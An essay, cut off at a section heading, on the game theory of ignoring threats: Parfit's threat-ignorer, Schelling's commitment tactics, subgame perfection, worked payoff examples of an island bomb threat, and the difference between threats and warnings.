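# Ignoring threats as a strategy: credibility, transparency and commitment in bargaining

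## Threats, warnings and credibility

Someone who follows the strategy of ignoring threats refuses every demand that comes with a threat, even when refusing would leave them worse off than giving in. They make this known beforehand, in the hope that nobody will then bother to threaten them. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked on the logic behind the strategy since the 1950s. The term "threat-ignorer" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 described an enslaved man who frees himself by becoming one.

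Ignoring a threat can work when carrying it out would hurt the threatener as well as the target. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat and would do better to drop it. The threat therefore works only if the target believes the threatener would carry it out anyway. Even a threatener who can make people believe this would end up suffering the loss if the target were sure to refuse, so he does better not to threaten such a target.

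### What separates a threat from a warning

The sentence "I shall do X unless you do Y" can be a threat or a warning. In Parfit's usage, it is a threat if doing X would be worse for both the speaker and the hearer, and a warning if doing X would be worse for the hearer but not for the speaker. A driver who makes it clear that he will ram any car that does not give way is making a threat, because the collision would damage his own car too. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police unless he leaves is giving a warning, because the call is almost no trouble for her and gets rid of him.

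The driver example comes from Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, and the trespasser example from Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Thomas Schelling was an American economist, and most of what follows about commitment is his. He defines a threat only by reference to the speaker, who announces something he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. This definition is close enough to Parfit's for present purposes, though philosophers dispute the borderline cases of both. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) distinguishes warnings from threats as speech acts. Someone who warns only vouches for the truth of what she says, while someone who makes a conditional threat both commits himself to a course of action and tells the hearer what to do.

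The distinction between threats and warnings matters because ignoring can protect a person only against threats. The landowner will call the police even if the trespasser is known to be stubborn, because doing so is in her interest, so a trespasser who ignores her warning gets arrested. But if the driver knows that the other car will not give way, he gains nothing by ramming it and has to pay for repairs.

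### The island game

Suppose two people share an island, and one of them has a bomb that would devastate it. He can demand work from the other and threaten to set off the bomb if she refuses. If he makes the threat, she either complies or refuses. If she refuses, he either sets off the bomb or backs down. The work raises his payoff by 4 and lowers hers by 4, and an explosion lowers each person's payoff by 100.

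| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens, she complies | +4 | −4 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he carries it out | −100 | −100 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he backs down | 0 | 0 |

How the two people act depends on their dispositions. A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a person may be able to change it. Parfit starts with someone who is never self-denying, which means that she never does what she believes will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, and a threat-ignorer always ignores threats, even at a loss to themselves. Suppose also that both people are transparent, so that each can read the other's dispositions without error. Real people are not transparent, but the assumption lets us ask which dispositions benefit the people who have them without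 also asking who can deceive whom.

The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means working out what the person with the last choice would do, treating that result as settled, and moving back to the choice before it.

If neither person is ever self-denying, the threatener will back down after a refusal, because exploding the bomb would lose him 100 and backing down would lose him nothing. The target foresees this, so she expects 0 from refusing and −4 from complying, and she refuses. The threatener gets 0 whether or not he makes the threat, so he may still make it, but it is empty.

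Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* solves a very similar game tree for conflicts between states. A challenger may make a demand, a defender may resist, and the challenger then holds firm or backs down. Backing down is humiliating and leaves the challenger worse off than if it had made no demand. A challenger that would back down therefore makes no demand, whereas the island numbers leave the two options tied.

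If the threatener is instead a known threat-fulfiller, the target knows that he will set off the bomb if she refuses, leaving both with −100. She prefers −4 to −100, so she complies. He foresees this, makes the threat and collects 4. As long as she gives in, he never has to set off the bomb, so his disposition to do something ruinous does him no harm.

Schelling quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards in western India who carried bullion through dangerous territory. If robbers approached, a bard threatened to gash himself with a dagger and, as a last resort, to stab himself in the heart, which would disgrace the robbers. By this account the bards were willing to die, and the robbers generally gave way. The source is a nineteenth-century book and may be unreliable, but it describes the right mechanism, in which the threat worked because everybody knew the bards would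 carry it out.

Finally, suppose the target is known to ignore threats and faces the same threat-fulfiller. If he threatens her, she will refuse, he will explode the bomb, and he will be at −100. He stays at 0 if he says nothing, so he says nothing, and she keeps the 4 that a more compliant person would have lost. This result depends on Parfit's threat-fulfiller accepting losses when he carries out threats but not when he decides whether to make them. A man who enjoyed threatening, or who did it out of habit, would threaten the ignorer anyway, and both would be at −100.

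In the first case, the threatener is never self-denying, so the target refuses because she does not believe him, as any sensible person would. In the last case, the target is a threat-ignorer and would refuse even a threat she fully believed. If she ever had to do so, she would end up 96 worse off than if she had complied.

### Credibility

A threat is credible if the other side believes it because the speaker would carry it out when the time came. A successful bluff is believed even though the speaker would not carry it out. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why it is hard to make threats that one would carry out. If a threat has value only because it influences what the other person does, then once she has acted, there is no general reason to expect that the threatener will want to go through with it. The same is true of promises.

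Zagare defines a credible threat more narrowly, as one that is rational to carry out because the challenger would rather fight than back down. This report calls that a warning. Zagare complains that the older theory of nuclear deterrence treated governments as rational when others deterred them and irrational when they threatened mutual destruction. The same complaint applies to the threat-fulfiller, who considers costs when making a threat but ignores them when carrying it out. Parfit answers it by acknowledging this exception openly and presenting it as a disposition that someone might have reason to acquire. Whether anyone can acquire such a disposition at will is a separate question.

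Schelling argues that a threat can be plausible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, rejecting a view he attributes to the game theorists Luce and Raiffa. His example is a guest who threatens to blow his brains out over his host's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Schelling says the host's decision depends on whether he knows that the guest has arranged to have to do it, just as it would if the guest threatened to throw scrambled eggs. In the island game, the target of a known threat-fulfiller would still comply if the threatener's own loss rose from 100 to 10,000, because her own choice would still be between −4 and −100. Schelling does allow that the threatener's loss matters once people make mistakes, since a committed threat may then go unheeded.

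The target need not be certain that the threat will be carried out either. She compares a certain loss of 4 with a possible loss of 100, so she does better to comply if she thinks the chance of an explosion is above 4 per cent. Schelling based a tactic on this, the threat that leaves something to chance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the Nobel prize that the two men shared, explains that a modest risk of war may be enough to deter, and that a threat is easier to believe when the threatener expects to lose less by carrying it out. On the island, a 5 per cent risk of explosion would be enough, and the threatener's expected loss would be 5 instead of 100. That threat is easier to believe, though a never self-denying threatener would still be unwilling to accept an expected loss of 5 for no gain.

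### Plans that stay rational

Game theorists could overlook the problem because their standard test for a stable outcome was the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. In one such equilibrium between two people who are both never self-denying, he threatens to explode the bomb if she refuses and plans to follow through, and she complies. He can do no better than +4 given her compliance, and she can do no better than −4 given his plan. But this equilibrium depends on his plan to explode the bomb, which he would never carry out if she refused.

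In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which requires a plan to be rational at every later point in the game, including points that play will never reach if all goes as expected. Karl-Göran Mäler said in his *Award ceremony speech* for Selten's 1994 Nobel prize that this excludes "empty" threats, which the threatener would have no interest in carrying out. In Econlib's example, an established firm threatens a price war against a newcomer. The newcomer realizes that the war would cost the firm more than it was worth, and enters the market. Selten first called plans that pass the test "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* he judged that word premature, kept it for a still stricter test, and renamed the original one "subgame perfect". He also pointed out that the property cannot be seen in a table of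 complete strategies, because the table does not show the order of moves.

A plan to ignore threats can also fail Selten's test. Suppose the threatener will carry out any threat he makes, and the target plans to refuse. He makes no threat, and neither can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But her plan fails the test because, once he has threatened, complying would cost her 4 and refusing would cost her 100. Like his explosion in the earlier example, her refusal works by being expected, and would be a bad choice if she had to carry it out. One could even describe her plan as a threat to do something worse for both of them if he threatens.

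### Commitment

Schelling's answer to the credibility problem was commitment, a step that removes one's later freedom to choose or attaches a penalty to using it. More options are usually better, but in bargaining they can be a weakness, because an opponent who knows that a bargainer is free to give way will wait for that to happen. Schelling's tactics all involve some ["voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice"](#). The classic example is the general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

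A threat is a kind of commitment. It settles, as Schelling observed, how a person will react, whereas an ordinary commitment settles what she will do. A threat is therefore a policy, meaning a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in each situation that may arise. Refusing whatever comes with a threat is also a policy. A person may keep to it because of her disposition, or because she has made it harmful to herself to depart from it.

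Suppose the threatener can attach a penalty to backing down. After a refusal, he gets −100 if he carries out the threat and loses the penalty if he doesn't, so he will carry it out only if the penalty is above 100. The target can likewise attach a penalty to compliance. If the threatener is certain to carry out the threat, she gets −100 by refusing and −4 minus the penalty by complying. Any penalty above 96 therefore makes refusal the better choice, and her plan to refuse passes Selten's test. Schelling worked through an example of this kind in which penalties come in a single size, and a player can lose because he is unable to impose a large enough penalty on himself. On the island, a penalty of 98 would bind the target but not the threatener.

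A target who is too obstinate to heed a threat, or who can convincingly pretend to be, may deter the other side from making one. But Schelling insisted that she must show her obstinacy before the threatener commits himself. If he learns of it only after committing himself, he will carry out the threat anyway, and both of them will lose 100.

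## How a threat-ignorer can end repeated coercion

In Parfit's story, the target becomes a threat-ignorer only after the threatener has made himself a threat-fulfiller and put her to work. Her change can still succeed, though it seems too late by Schelling's rule about timing, because the threatener has to keep renewing his threat. If she changes between one threat and the next, he learns of it while he is still free not to make the next threat.

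### Parfit's "My Slavery"

Parfit's story has the same bomb and demand for work as the island game, but the threatener repeats his threat regularly. Both people are at first transparent and never self-denying. The threatener then makes one change in himself, becoming a threat-fulfiller. Killing him would not free the target, because the bomb will go off unless he regularly dials a secret number.

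The only limit on his power is that he must leave her life worth living. If he didn't, she would have no reason to prefer work to the explosion, and she would refuse. He would then carry out his threat and die with her.

The target can end the coercion by making herself a threat-ignorer. The threatener sees that she has changed, realizes that another threat would end in an explosion, and stops making threats. Parfit (2001) retold the story in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a threatener who is still trying to enslave the target, so she changes to stay free, but the reasoning is the same.

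The threatener had to change himself first because a threat that would leave him worse off if he carried it out has no force on its own, however often he repeats it. Shavell and Spier (1996), in *Threats without Binding Commitment*, studied a threatener who cannot bind himself to carry out his threat after a refusal, or to hold back after a payment. He cannot extract any money if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, point out that this is true even if the two sides deal with each other forever. Shavell and Spier (2002), the published version of the 1996 paper, explicitly assumes that nobody can carry out the same threat twice, which is also true of the island bomb. With such a weapon, the slavery depends entirely on the threatener's disposition to carry out his threats.

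### What the argument assumes

The argument that the target can free herself has four premises:

1. She can make herself a threat-ignorer.
2. The threatener sees that she has done so before he next threatens her.
3. Unless he is fulfilling a threat, he avoids anything that he expects to leave him worse off.
4. Making a threat does not count as fulfilling one.

Given these premises, he is in the same position as a threat-fulfiller who meets a known threat-ignorer in the one-demand game. So he makes no threat, and she has no reason to keep working for him.

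If she cannot change, she will go on complying, because each time he threatens her she will prefer work to death. Parfit thought the change might be difficult, since perhaps nobody can become disposed to ignore threats without believing that it is rational to ignore them, and it is hard to acquire a belief merely because it would be useful. She might need a hypnotist, who would also have to make her forget why she had hired him. Her new disposition could not include an exception for threats that would be disastrous to ignore, because the bomb threat is one of them. Parfit quotes the philosopher David Gauthier's remark that any such qualification might make the disposition less valuable to acquire.

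If she becomes a threat-ignorer and he does not see it, she will be worse off than if she had remained a slave. He will repeat his usual threat, expecting her to give in, and her refusal will kill them both. If he believed she had changed, she would be free even if she had not. She would do best to pretend, because she could still give in if he threatened her anyway. Parfit assumes that people are transparent partly to rule out such deception.

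Without the third premise, he might threaten her even though he stood to lose by it. He might also threaten her if he forgot that she had changed, as he does in Parfit's sequel when he wants a coconut.

The last premise is needed because the threatener could have threatened in advance to keep making threats even if she became a threat-ignorer. His disposition to fulfil threats would then make him threaten her again. Parfit remarks that he has "foolishly" failed to make that advance threat.

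The story also depends on Parfit's threatener making a new threat each time he wants something, which leaves intervals in which she can safely change. Suppose he had instead announced on the first day that he would explode the bomb if she ever stopped working. That threat would still be in force after she changed, and he would carry it out when she stopped work.

None of this would help her against a warning, where the threatener would gain from doing the harm. Shavell and Spier found that if the two sides deal with each other for a fixed number of periods, the victim pays nothing and suffers the harm. In the last period the threatener would do the harm even if she had paid, so she does not pay, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. If there is no last period, there is an equilibrium in which she keeps paying and he holds back because he wants the future payments. If she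 ignored him, he would have no reason to hold back.

### How much risk is worth taking

Parfit admits that the target cannot be certain of success, since the threatener might still make a new threat. He thinks the risk would be small, because a new threat would clearly be worse for the threatener, and worth taking, because slavery is so wretched. The amount of risk the target can accept depends on what she would lose by complying.

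*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, sets out the victim's choice as a table of payoffs in which she resists or complies and the threatener punishes her or accepts her refusal. Ellsberg lists several ways for the threatener to raise her estimate of the risk of punishment, including binding himself, putting up a forfeit and appearing irrational. He stresses that this estimate is subjective, so she can calculate how much risk to accept but not how much she faces.

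Suppose that a free life on the island is worth 10 to the target in each period, and that her discount factor is 0.9, meaning she gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Her freedom is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If death is worth 0, she loses 100 in an explosion, as she did when the island game had only one demand. If she has to give up 4 in every period, she keeps 6, and her life is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60.

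The largest demand the threatener can sustain is 10 a period. Her life would then be worth 0, and she would be indifferent between slavery and death. If he demanded 12, she would lose 2 every period and would rather he set off the bomb.

Suppose she faces only one risk in becoming a threat-ignorer, and it comes at the start. With probability p, he threatens her anyway and carries out the threat. Otherwise she is free for good. Ignoring is worth 100(1 − p) to her and complying is worth 60, so ignoring is better if p is below 40 per cent. If he were going to make only one demand, complying would be worth 96 and the threshold would be 4 per cent, as in the original island game. The table shows how the break-even risk rises with the number of demands she expects, one per period from now on.

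| Demands she expects | Value of complying with all of them | Highest single risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92.4 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 83.6 | 16.4% |
| 10 | 73.9 | 26.1% |
| 20 | 64.9 | 35.1% |
| No end | 60.0 | 40.0% |

Repetition strengthens the case for refusing because changing her disposition once saves her from every later demand, while in this example she risks an explosion only once. Each further demand she expects adds to what she would lose by complying, but her loss from an explosion stays at 100.

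If the demands never end, her discount factor doesn't affect the 40 per cent figure, because discounting reduces the value of freedom and slavery in the same proportion. The figure rises with the amount he takes. If he took 9 a period, her life as a slave would be worth only 10, and she would do better to ignore him even at an 89 per cent risk. A threatener who takes nearly everything therefore gives her more reason to change than one who takes little. Parfit remarks that for someone whose alternative was slavery, death would hardly be a loss.

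### If the risk comes back every period

The danger may not pass after one period. A threatener who is liable to forget that she has changed could forget in any period, and the same is true of one who is liable to lose his temper. Suppose that in every period there is a probability q that he threatens her and explodes the bomb before she gets that period's 10. Let V be the value to her of ignoring him from now on. With probability 1 − q she survives, gets 10, and faces the same situation in the next period, so

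V = (1 − q)(10 + 0.9V).

She breaks even when V equals 60, the value of slavery. Putting 60 in place of V gives

60 = (1 − q)(10 + 54) = 64(1 − q),

so 1 − q = 0.9375 and q = 6.25 per cent. Ignoring is better than complying only if the risk in each period is below that.

This is much closer to the 4 per cent for a single demand than to the 40 per cent for a single risk, because each time she runs the risk she saves only the 4 she would have paid in that period. The figure is higher than 4 per cent because she now has less to lose. At the break-even point she is risking a life worth only 64, compared with 100 for someone who faces one demand and is free afterwards.

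If the risk were 6.25 per cent in each period, an explosion would occur after 16 periods on average, and she would have only a 52 per cent chance of surviving the first ten. Repeated demands therefore help her case a great deal if the danger lies mainly in the first confrontation, but much less if every refusal is dangerous. Parfit's forgetful threatener poses the recurring kind of danger, so his lapses would have to be rare.

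### Threats made in small steps

The island bomb destroys everything or nothing, but Schwarz and Sonin show that a threatener who can take smaller steps may be able to extract regular payments without becoming a threat-fulfiller. In their model, an aggressor can respond to a missed payment with a visible action that has some chance of starting a war. War would hurt the aggressor too, but he takes the risk because the victim will stop paying for good if he doesn't respond.

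They illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who had a copy of secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. Publishing them could have made him a despised traitor in both countries, and the French crown was at first reluctant to give him anything. D'Eon then published small pieces of the correspondence in a pamphlet. France let him stay in England and paid him an allowance.

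The same method could work on the island. Suppose the threatener can answer each refusal with a step that has probability p of exploding the bomb, and he expects the target to go back to work in the next period if they survive. Her work is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 to him from the time she resumes, or 36 now, because he has to wait one period. He loses 100 if the bomb explodes, so the step is worth taking if 100p is less than 36(1 − p), or p is below about 26 per cent. By the calculation in the last section, she prefers to keep working if the risk from each refusal is above 6.25 per cent. Any risk between these two figures could therefore keep her in slavery, even if he is never self-denying.

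A transparent threat-ignorer would still escape. If the threatener can see that she will never go back to work, he has no future income to protect and no reason to endanger himself. But if he thinks she is only holding out for a while, he will take the step again after each refusal, and he can make this recurring risk high enough that ignoring him is a mistake.

### When the target expects only one demand

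A target who expects a single demand of 4 can save at most 4 by becoming a threat-ignorer, whereas the slave can save 40. The change may also have drawbacks, such as the need for hypnosis and the lasting danger that somebody will threaten her by mistake. Parfit describes a version of the story in which a rescue party has just landed, so the target will soon be free if she hands over one more coconut. He argues that it would then be rational for her to try to lose the disposition that had protected her.

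Often she will not know how many demands to expect. Suppose she thinks that meeting a demand will lead to another with probability r. The expected cost of complying, C, is the 4 she pays now plus the discounted cost of any later demands. This gives C = 4 + 0.9rC, or C = 4/(1 − 0.9r). If there is an even chance of another demand each time, C is about 7.3, and she should accept a single risk of up to 7.3 per cent. If the chance is nine in ten, the figure is about 21 per cent. The case for ignoring the threat is close to its strongest only if she is fairly sure that the demands will continue.

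The threatener therefore wants her to believe that each demand is the last. Once she has paid, he has no reason to explode the bomb, which would hurt him too, but he could gain by asking again. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, writing about coercion between states, argue that a coercer must make a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat, and that the target is more likely to refuse without that promise. Concern about later challenges may also help explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes these failures to the damage that appeasing an aggressor does to the target's reputation.

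Schwarz and Sonin apply similar reasoning to large payments. A single payment is unlikely to buy peace if nobody can enforce the promise, because the stronger side can come back for more. On the island, this also limits how much the threatener can take at once. If the target could trust him to leave her alone afterwards, she would give up as much as 100 in one payment, if she had it. But if she expects him to take 10 in every later period, her future is worth nothing to her, so she will give up no more than 10 now.

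## Which demands count as threats

The target on the island deals with one person, and she knows what he would lose by setting off the bomb. Most people also get demands from lenders, tax offices and shopkeepers, and anyone who refused them all would soon lose her house. A threat-ignorer needs a test that separates threats from other demands and that threateners cannot easily evade.

### Four cases

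The definition in Parfit (1984) compares the speaker's doing what he announces with his not doing it, once the hearer has refused. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, uses a definition of David Gauthier's that makes this comparison explicit: carrying out a threat makes the speaker's own life go worse than not carrying it out.

Suppose a borrower stops paying her mortgage and the lender writes that it will repossess the house. If the house would sell for more than the lender could ever collect from her, repossession is in its interest, so the letter is a warning and she will lose her home if she ignores it. If the house is worth little and the legal costs are high, the lender would do better to accept smaller payments, and the same letter is a threat. She can't tell which it is from the wording. She would have to know something about house prices, and about whether the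 lender would repossess at a loss to keep its other borrowers paying.

It is harder to say whether a state that punishes crime is making a threat or giving a warning. Prison is expensive and punishing a thief cannot undo the theft, so if we consider one thief alone, the state seems to be making a threat. Finkelstein finds the same structure in the police practice of shooting at fleeing suspects. The officer threatens to shoot to make the suspect stop, and if the suspect keeps running, the threat has failed. Finkelstein considers the reply that shooting him deters other suspects, but rejects it as a moral justification because it uses one person as an example to the rest. Parfit's definition, however, is about interests. If the state gains enough by deterring others, it is better off punishing the thief, so he has received a warning. A reputation for ignoring the law won't help him, because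 exempting him would invite everyone else to claim the same exemption.

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* classes laws as threats in the broadest sense. That is a normal use of the word, but someone who refused every demand it covers would repeatedly be imprisoned for breaking the law.

Suppose a seller would accept 6 for a chair and a buyer would pay up to 10. The seller asks for 9 and says he will walk away if he doesn't get it. This is a warning if another customer is ready to pay 9, but a threat if there is nobody else, because by walking away he would lose a sale at 7 or 8 that both of them would have preferred to no sale. Parfit accepts that hard bargaining of this kind can be a threat, and one of his examples is a threat-fulfiller who refuses to co-operate unless he gets the largest share of the benefits. A strict threat-ignorer would therefore sometimes turn down a price that was better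 for her than no sale.

A falling boulder is neither a threat nor a warning, because it communicates nothing and has no interests. Anyone in its path should move, since staying put would not deter future boulders. A threatener may therefore gain by making himself as hard to deter as he can.

### Worse off than what?

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" uses a different comparison. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the hearer's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events (the baseline), and an offer if it makes them better. A robber who demands money at gunpoint is making a threat, because his victim would normally have kept both her money and her life. The chair seller is making an offer, because without him the buyer would have no chair. This fits ordinary speech better than Parfit's definition. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement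 Approach to Coercion* (2010), the vast majority of later accounts follow Nozick in treating coercion as pressure that one person puts on another's will through threats.

"Expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason, and who says one day that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer relative to a statistical baseline, which is what usually happens, but a threat relative to a moral baseline, because the owner should not beat the slave or own him.

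The statistical baseline also gives odd results when habits change. *Coercion*, a 2026 ethics course handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe an account that errs the other way. If Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to change it for a fee, the account counts this as coercion. The same notes report that Alan Wertheimer, who favours a moral baseline, thinks several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

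Someone deciding whether to ignore a threat needs to know whether refusing will protect her. Baselines can't settle this, because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson calls such accounts "coercee-focused". Whether a refusal deters anyone depends on what the threatener stands to lose. A gunman who would be glad of an excuse to shoot leaves his victim far below any sensible baseline, and he will still shoot her if she refuses. Even if a moral baseline shows that he wrongs her, it doesn't follow that she should keep her wallet.

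### Nesov's objection

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov starts from a definition of blackmail based on what people regard as the default, in which the other party does nothing, and then argues against it. Under this definition, blackmail leaves the target with two options that are both worse than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary trade, the options are better than the default.

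Nesov objects that by the time someone has to decide whether to pay, the default is no longer available. She has two options, and their payoffs don't show what would have happened if nobody had approached her. If she may pick any default, she could pick one in which her car is wrecked, and leaving it intact would then count as a charitable gift. Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is just what it feels like when the mind has already decided not to co-operate. If so, the advice to refuse blackmail relies on intuition to identify it.

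His readers proposed several ways to fix the default:

- It is whatever people in that situation expect of each other. A man who will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000 is a blackmailer, even though he proposes to do nothing. The same reader admitted that in a firefighters' strike both sides can feel blackmailed.
- It is what the other person ought to do. This is the moral baseline again, and a shopkeeper who sells food to a starving family falls below it.
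- It is whatever costs the other person no effort. Blowing up a car takes trouble, and so does giving someone food. But another reader pointed out that a madman who enjoys blowing up cars is surely a blackmailer when he asks for $10,000 to stop.
- It is what the other person would do if he thought the target incapable of responding to incentives. A decent man would then simply save the child, so his demand for money is blackmail. Someone who cared nothing for children would let the child drown, so his demand is trade.

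The last proposal is the most useful to a threat-ignorer, because it tests whether the harm depends on her willingness to pay. It also gives sensible results in the earlier cases. A lender would repossess a valuable house even from a borrower who could not be influenced, and a boulder falls whether or not the person below can be influenced. Nesov replied that an agent who cannot respond to incentives is not well defined, since it is unclear what such an agent would do. This objection to the general definition is fair, but a threat-ignorer can ask the narrower question of whether the person making the demand would have made it of someone he knew would refuse.

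Another reader's practical version of the same test is whether he wants the other person to pick him or somebody else. He wants to be picked by traders but not by threateners, because paying a trader encourages people to stock things he might want to buy, while paying a blackmailer encourages people to dig up secrets.

### Preferences changed to order

A threatener who understands this distinction can try to make his demand count as a warning. Suppose the man on the island has himself hypnotised to enjoy punishing refusals so much that an explosion after a refusal is worth +1 to him instead of −100. (Enjoying explosions in general would not help, because he would then set off the bomb even if she worked, so she would have no reason to work.) By Parfit's definition, his demand is now a warning. He gains 1 even from a target who is certain to refuse, so her reputation for refusing no longer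 deters him from making the demand. If she obeys warnings, he gets 4, and seeing the hypnotist was worthwhile.

Delegation can have the same effect. In Finkelstein's example, Abigail is having an affair with Burt and wants to stop him from applying for a job. She threatens to tell his wife about the affair, but telling would hurt Abigail too, so Burt has no reason to believe her. But she could pay someone else to tell his wife if he applies. A messenger who has no discretion and nothing to lose will go through with it, so the messenger is giving Burt a warning rather than a threat.

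One of Nesov's readers noticed that people have an incentive to make themselves sadistic so that "their threats can look like offers". He suggested asking why they became that way, since they would not have changed themselves unless they expected their target to respond to incentives. On this view, the target should judge the demand by the preferences of whoever chose the change or hired the messenger. When the man on the island went to the hypnotist, he would still have lost 100 from an explosion. He went only because he expected his target to give in, so she should treat his demand as a threat.

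If he knows in advance that she will refuse, he can again use backward induction, this time before he changes his preferences. He foresees that after the change he will threaten her, she will refuse, and he will blow them both up. That outcome is worth −100 to him under his present preferences, so he keeps them. The table compares three rules the target might be known to follow, giving her payoff against a man who was always vindictive and against one who is deciding whether to become vindictive.

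| Her rule | Always vindictive | Could make himself vindictive |
|---|---|---|
| Obey anyone who would now gain by the harm | −4 | −4 (he changes) |
| Obey unless he changed in order to make her pay | −4 | 0 (he doesn't change) |
| Refuse both | −100 | 0 (he doesn't change) |

The middle rule is best, but to follow it she has to know his history. Parfit's transparency would not be enough, because it shows her his present dispositions but not how he acquired them. A disposition to punish only refusals looks suspicious, but many people are vindictive by temperament and never chose to be. Firms also send out clerks with no discretion for innocent reasons, such as wanting to treat all their customers alike. Someone may also hide the fact that he wants to do what he threatens. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* discusses a leader who says he will annex land he has always coveted unless the other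 side withdraws its forces. He has reason to feign reluctance, because if the other side sees how much he wants the land, it may expect him to take it anyway. A threat-ignorer who believed he was reluctant would refuse and lose the land.

If the target cannot tell the two kinds of men apart, she has to treat them alike. Suppose that for every man who was always vindictive there are m others who would become so if it paid. She loses 4(1 + m) if she obeys them all. She loses 100 if she refuses them all, because the one vindictive man blows her up and the others never become vindictive. Refusing is therefore better only if m is above 24, so fewer than 4 per cent of the men can be naturally vindictive. This also assumes that the others learn her rule before going to the hypnotist, which is Schelling's point about timing again.

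### Exploitation by warnings

Even a target who recognised every threat disguised as a warning would have no defence against genuine warnings. Parfit remarks that if people are never self-denying, the strong can exploit the weak "not with threats but with warnings", because harming the weak when they make no concessions may not be worse for the strong. Suppose a strong neighbour demands 4 from the target and says that otherwise he will drive her off her field. If he did, she would lose 20 and he would gain some land. Whatever her reputation, she does better to give him the 4 than to lose 20.

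*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* describes how Western warships threatened to shell East Asian ports unless local rulers signed treaties granting extraterritorial rights. If the Western powers had little to lose by shelling a port, a ruler's reputation for stubbornness would not have protected it.

Parfit says that someone who is merely a threat-ignorer cannot rise above the Status Quo, a world where everyone is transparent and never self-denying. She gains only by avoiding losses to threat-fulfillers, and exploitation by warnings is already part of the Status Quo. He thinks the weak might do better as threat-fulfillers if they had weapons that could destroy both sides, and that this may be partly why the French general Pierre Gallois welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the weak would lose this protection if the strong became threat-ignorers, so a disposition to ignore threats could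 protect victims but also remove the only restraint on the strong.

### What mistakes cost

If the target mistakes a warning for a threat and refuses, she suffers the harm and deters nobody. On the island, this mistake would leave her 96 worse off. If she mistakes a threat for a warning and obeys, she gives 4 to someone who would have backed down, or who would have left her alone if he had known she would refuse.

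Suppose the demand is D, the harm is H, and she thinks the speaker will do the harm with probability w if she refuses. On this one occasion, refusing is better for her if the expected harm, wH, is less than D, which means w is below D/H. For the bomb, D/H is 4 per cent. A borrower who owes 5,000 in arrears and would lose 50,000 with her house should refuse only if she puts the chance of repossession below 10 per cent.

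Hard bargaining is much safer to refuse. Suppose the buyer of the chair thinks the seller would settle for 7. By asking for 9, he is demanding an extra 2 from her, and if she loses the chair, she loses the 3 she would have gained by buying it at 7. She can hold out even if there is a 60 per cent chance that he means to walk away. These limits take only the present demand into account, and they are higher if paying now would lead to further demands, as it did for the slave on the island.

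## Ways to bind oneself to refuse, and how they have worked

A target who recognises a threat still has to refuse it. On the island, refusing a threat-fulfiller leaves her 96 worse off than giving in, so she may well abandon a mere resolution to refuse. Schelling collected ways to make a refusal binding. These work only if they keep the target from changing her mind and the threatener learns of them before he commits himself. He will also look for ways to undo them.

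### Being unable to comply

One way to bind oneself to refuse a threat is to make compliance impossible. Schelling suggests that someone could escape extortion by having her assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand she uses to sign cheques. Banks use time locks, which keep a vault shut until a set hour even if a robber threatens the manager. The lock deters only robbers who know about it, so the bank has to advertise it. Some trucks likewise carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks.

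A target can also make a threat pointless by acting before anyone makes it, so that she can no longer comply. Schelling thinks this is her best defence. His example is a police officer with numbered tickets that he cannot erase. If the officer writes down the car's licence number before he speaks to the driver, the driver has no reason to threaten him.

Under a secret ballot, a voter can still vote as she was told, but she cannot prove it, so a threatener cannot punish only the people who disobeyed him. Schelling stresses that secrecy must be mandatory. If voters could choose to show their ballots, the threatener would demand to see them. A voter who can photograph her ballot has therefore lost some of her protection.

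Measures meant to stop people from giving in to a threat rarely make it impossible. Robbers can wait with the manager until a time-locked vault opens. Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims in 1991, but a family whose money is frozen may still be able to borrow from friends or draw on an account abroad. A freeze also keeps the family from using the money for ordinary expenses such as rent.

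### Being unreachable

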